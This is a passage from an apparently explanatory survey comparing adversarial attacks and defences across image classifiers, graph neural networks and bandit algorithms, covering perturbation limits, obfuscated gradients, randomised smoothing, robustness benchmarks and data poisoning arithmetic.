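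Choi and colleagues note that fraudsters already link to honest nodes or imitate their features, so a recorded fraud graph contains manipulation even before an attack is simulated. The labels can also be incomplete. In 2022, He and colleagues criticised the common practice of treating the reviews that a platform filtered out as the fake ones, because this misses every fake that got past the filter. A detector trained on such labels learns to recognise the less successful fraudsters, and an experiment that uses the same labels can't measure how many others the detector misses.

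The models in these experiments may also differ from those that companies use. Bahi judges that companies seldom deploy the graph architectures at the top of public leaderboards, and a deployed fraud detection system may combine a graph model with other checks. An attack that fools the graph model might then fail against the whole system, but testing this would require access to the system or cooperation from its operator.

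## Comparison with adversarial examples in image classification

In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters one picture and the classifier's weights stay fixed. Most attacks on graph models also make a small change to the input, but they alter edges instead of pixels. Attacks on bandit algorithms differ more, because they falsify data while the algorithm is still learning from it. The table compares the most-studied version of each.

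| | Images | Graphs | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values | Edges, features or new nodes | Rewards, as they arrive |
| Smallest change | A barely visible shift in one colour | A whole edge | Any amount, unless rewards are clicks |
| Usual limit | A maximum for each pixel, such as 8/255 | A number of edges | None in advance; the attacker keeps the total low |
| Main difficulty | Thousands of pixels to adjust together | Millions of possible edges | Unknown mean rewards |
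| Can a person check that the right answer is unchanged? | Usually, by looking | Rarely, except on synthetic graphs | No need: false rewards don't change the best arm |
| What else the change affects | No other picture | Nearby nodes, or all nodes after retraining | Every later choice |
| Timing | After training | Before or after training | During learning |
| Measure of success | Accuracy under attack | Misclassified targets or lost accuracy | Choices of the target arm, and the attack cost |

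### Pixels, edges and rewards

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard image classification benchmark, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If a classifier's score were a sum of these numbers with weights $w_i$, an attacker who could change each number by $\eta$ could shift the score by $\eta\sum_i|w_i|$. With $\eta=8/255$, about 3 per cent of the range, and an average $|w_i|$ of 0.05, the score would shift by 4.8, although each number would contribute only 0.0016 on average.

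A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attacker moves in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step of projected gradient descent as

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big),$$

where proj returns any entry beyond 8/255 to that limit. They use $\alpha=2/255$, so each gradient has to be accurate only over that distance before the attacker computes a new one.

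On a graph, the gradient is used to estimate the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge, which is a much larger change. In the earlier example of a one-layer GCN, it ranks two possible changes in the wrong order. The target has neighbours of its own class with eight links each, and the attacker can either delete one of those edges or link the target to a node of the other class that also has eight links. Leaving out the target's own degree, the gradient gives an effect of $1/\sqrt9$, or 0.333, for adding the edge and 0.315 for deleting one. But adding a whole edge also raises the partner's degree, so the actual effect is only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316, compared with 0.333 for deleting an edge.

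The gradient for an edge can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is the sum of two ReLU units with inputs 0.1 and −0.2, and a new edge would lower the first input by 1 and raise the second by 1. For a tiny fraction of the edge, only the first unit responds, so the gradient is −1. Adding the whole edge lowers the first unit's output from 0.1 to 0 and raises the second's from 0 to 0.8, so the margin increases by 0.7. Fractional edges allow smaller steps, but Mujkanovic and colleagues name the gap between fractional and whole edges as one of the main weaknesses of using them.

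An attacker of a bandit algorithm hardly has to search for a perturbation. In Jun and colleagues' attack, a formula gives the amount to subtract from each reward. But the attacker has to estimate the mean rewards and can't undo earlier changes. An image attacker, by contrast, can try many altered images on a copy of the model and use only the best one.

### A maximum, a count and a running total

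The usual limits measure different things. The pixel limit allows the attacker to change every number in the picture, each by a little. The edge budget allows a few complete changes. The bandit attack cost adds up changes of any size over the whole run, and researchers usually ask how large it must be for the attack to succeed. Image research has a similar measure. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define a classifier's robustness on a picture as the size of the smallest change that makes it err,

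$$r(x)=\min_\delta\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y.$$

Because of these differences, success rates from the three fields are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, an undefended classifier correctly labelled 94.78 per cent of the original images and 0.00 per cent of the attacked ones, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. A GCN on Cora-ML still had 75.5 per cent accuracy after Metattack had changed 5 per cent of the edges. This doesn't show that the GCN is more robust, because each image had its own budget of pixel changes, while all the nodes shared 399 edge changes. Nettack's direct attacks are a better comparison because they gave each target its own budget, and they left the GCN correct on 1 per cent of its targets.

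### Whether the right answer has changed

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the pixel limit, which is meant to ensure that a person would still give the picture its original label, doesn't always do so. They trained a classifier that correctly labelled 73.71 per cent of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The researchers then asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 altered pictures that the classifier got wrong. They accepted the original label if two of the four gave it, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer matched their original labels. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

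If the three people had labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90 per cent. The evidence is thin, since all three belonged to the research team and also misjudged some unaltered pictures. But their accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the attacked versions, so the attacks had an effect.

The same problem arose on the synthetic graphs, where attacks with large edge budgets often changed a node's most probable label. In images, the problem seems to grow as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pictures made to fool a robust network misled people more easily than pictures made to fool an ordinary one. A robust network ignores much of the faint noise that people also ignore, so an attacker has to alter features that people use.

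Robust classifiers can also disagree with people when nobody has altered a photograph to fool them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four robust classifiers in pairs, using an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which the two classifiers in a pair strongly disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, and each classifier matched their choices about half the time. The average across all four had to be 50 per cent, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and exactly one had to match each choice. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

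It is more informative to compare the participants with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Human judgement is the reference here, as the Bayes classifier was on synthetic graphs, and a model can be stable under small changes but still have its decision boundaries in the wrong place.

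For bandit algorithms, there is little question of whether an attack changes the correct answer. The best arm is the one with the highest true mean reward, and a false reward does not change that mean.

### What one change affects

At test time, an image classifier treats each picture separately. An attacker with a set of $n$ pictures therefore faces $n$ independent problems:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)=\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

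On a graph, the attacker has to use one altered graph for all nodes, so attacks on separate nodes can't simply be added up, as the collective certificates showed. But the attacker can also mislead the model about one node by changing another. Zügner and colleagues wrote that it was unclear beforehand whether this would help or harm robustness, since predictions that draw on several nodes might be steadier, but a single change might also spread. The experiments showed both effects. Having many genuine neighbours protects a node, but an attacker can reach a target through neighbours under the attacker's control.

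In a bandit algorithm, each choice depends on earlier rewards. A false reward changes the average reward recorded for an action, which affects the next choice and therefore the next reward the algorithm receives. The attacker can respond to each choice. An image attack changes one prediction and doesn't affect how the classifier handles the next image.

A poisoned graph model falls between these cases. It learns once from the altered graph, and the false edges then affect all its predictions until someone retrains it on better data.

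### The image defences that failed in 2018

Image researchers once tested new defences mostly against weak attacks that took no account of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues say this changed with a paper by Carlini and Wagner, who showed that an attacker could easily bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences and broke seven.

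The seven defences relied, sometimes unintentionally, on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, a tiny change usually does not alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stays where it started. But a change of 8/255 can still push many pixels to the next level. The attacker can find such changes by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient, then testing the altered image on the complete defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues later used the same method on GNNGuard, whose cut-off also hides the gradient.

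Some weak defences continued to appear after 2018. RobustBench listed four published image defences in late 2020 that had at most 1.35 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, including one with 0.00 per cent. A 2018 classifier trained on adversarial examples had 44.04 per cent accuracy, and the best model in late 2020 had 65.87 per cent.

Researchers adopted adaptive attacks as the standard test for image defences well before they did so for graph defences. Most graph defences then failed this test in much the same way as image defences had. Robust bandit algorithms have avoided this problem because their guarantees cover every attacker within the stated limits, including one who knows the algorithm. The weakness of these guarantees is their assumption about what the attacker sees before acting.

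### Image robustness in 2026

Even with adversarial training, the best published image classifiers are far from fully robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy under attacks limited to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best figure is 44.78 per cent. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it is 62.12 per cent with a smaller limit of 4/255. Nearly all of these ImageNet models used only the standard training images, and higher scores have been reported for much larger models trained on web-scale collections.

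All three records come from *MeanSparse* (2024), in which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues modified classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. Their method replaces an internal feature with its average over the training pictures whenever the two are close, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. On CIFAR-10 this raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' model from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. The replaced features also pass no gradient back to the attacker, as in the rounding example, so part of the gain could come from a weaker test. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the unmodified model first on CIFAR-10.

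Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with a conventionally trained one of the same or a similar design and found average drops of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the pairs were only approximate matches, but the drop remained when Bunzel excluded them.

Larger models and more data won't easily close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and extrapolated from the results to predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90 per cent, close to their estimate of human accuracy. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors used to train large language models.

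### What carried over to graphs and bandits

Graph researchers borrowed surrogate models directly from work on images, where pictures that fool one classifier often fool another. Nettack depends on this kind of transfer. Bandit attackers need surrogates less, because the common algorithms follow short published formulas and some attacks work even when the attacker doesn't know which algorithm is in use.

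Adversarial training also worked on graphs, but only after Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training. Image researchers didn't have this problem because their test images are normally absent from the training data. Bandit algorithms have no separate training phase, so their nearest equivalent to adversarial training is the wider error margin that robust algorithms use to allow for possible corruption.

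Randomised smoothing had to change more. For images, the operator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in many copies of the picture and takes a vote. If the correct class wins a share $p$ of the votes, then after a change $\delta$ it still wins at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The prediction is safe as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 95 per cent of the votes, that is 0.41.

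An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a total change of 1.74, measured as Euclidean distance. The operator would need $\sigma=1.06$, more than the whole range from black to white, to certify the prediction against that attacker with the same share of votes. Smoothing therefore works better when the limit applies to the total change than when it applies to each pixel. Adding this kind of noise to a graph would produce fractional edges everywhere, so Bojchevski and colleagues delete and add whole edges at random. Lykouris and colleagues' bandit algorithm is loosely similar to smoothing in its use of randomly drawn copies.

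### Are attacks on bandit algorithms adversarial examples?

Xu and colleagues' survey defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker deliberately designs to make a model err. A false reward fits this definition because it is in a sense an input, but it differs from the usual case, in which a trained model misclassifies one altered input. UCB correctly averages the rewards it receives and chooses sensibly based on those averages, but the attacker has corrupted the rewards it learns from.

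Garcelon and colleagues' attack on a single reader is the closest case to an image attack. Malware rewrites the browsing history that a contextual bandit algorithm uses to choose an article. Even in this case, the algorithm then learns from the false history.

Data poisoning is a better comparison, and the survey counts Nettack as an example. The survey also mentions malware samples collected from the web, which attackers can poison by submitting files. Outsiders can similarly influence the data of a news site that learns from clicks.

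Poisoning an image classifier's training data closely resembles feeding fake ratings to a bandit algorithm. Suppose a classifier reduces each picture to one number and picks the class with the nearer average. Class A has 90 training pictures with an average of 0, and class B has an average of 1, so the boundary is at 0.5. If an attacker adds ten false pictures with the value 3 and the label A, the average for A rises to 0.3 and the boundary moves to 0.65. The classifier then assigns an unaltered B picture with the value 0.6 to class A. Fake ratings shift the average of a bandit's arm by the same arithmetic. The match is closest when the attacker falsifies a log before the bandit algorithm starts, because the attacker then works on a fixed set of data, as in image poisoning.

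During an online attack, however, the costs grow very differently. To shift the average of $n$ genuine pictures by $s$, using false ones that lie $D$ from that average, the attacker needs

$$m=\frac{s\,n}{D-s}$$

of them. That is 10 for 90 genuine pictures and 1,000 for 9,000. If the operator keeps collecting genuine pictures, the attacker has to keep adding false ones in proportion. A misled bandit algorithm, by contrast, collects few of the genuine rewards that would correct its mistake, so the attack cost can stay logarithmic.
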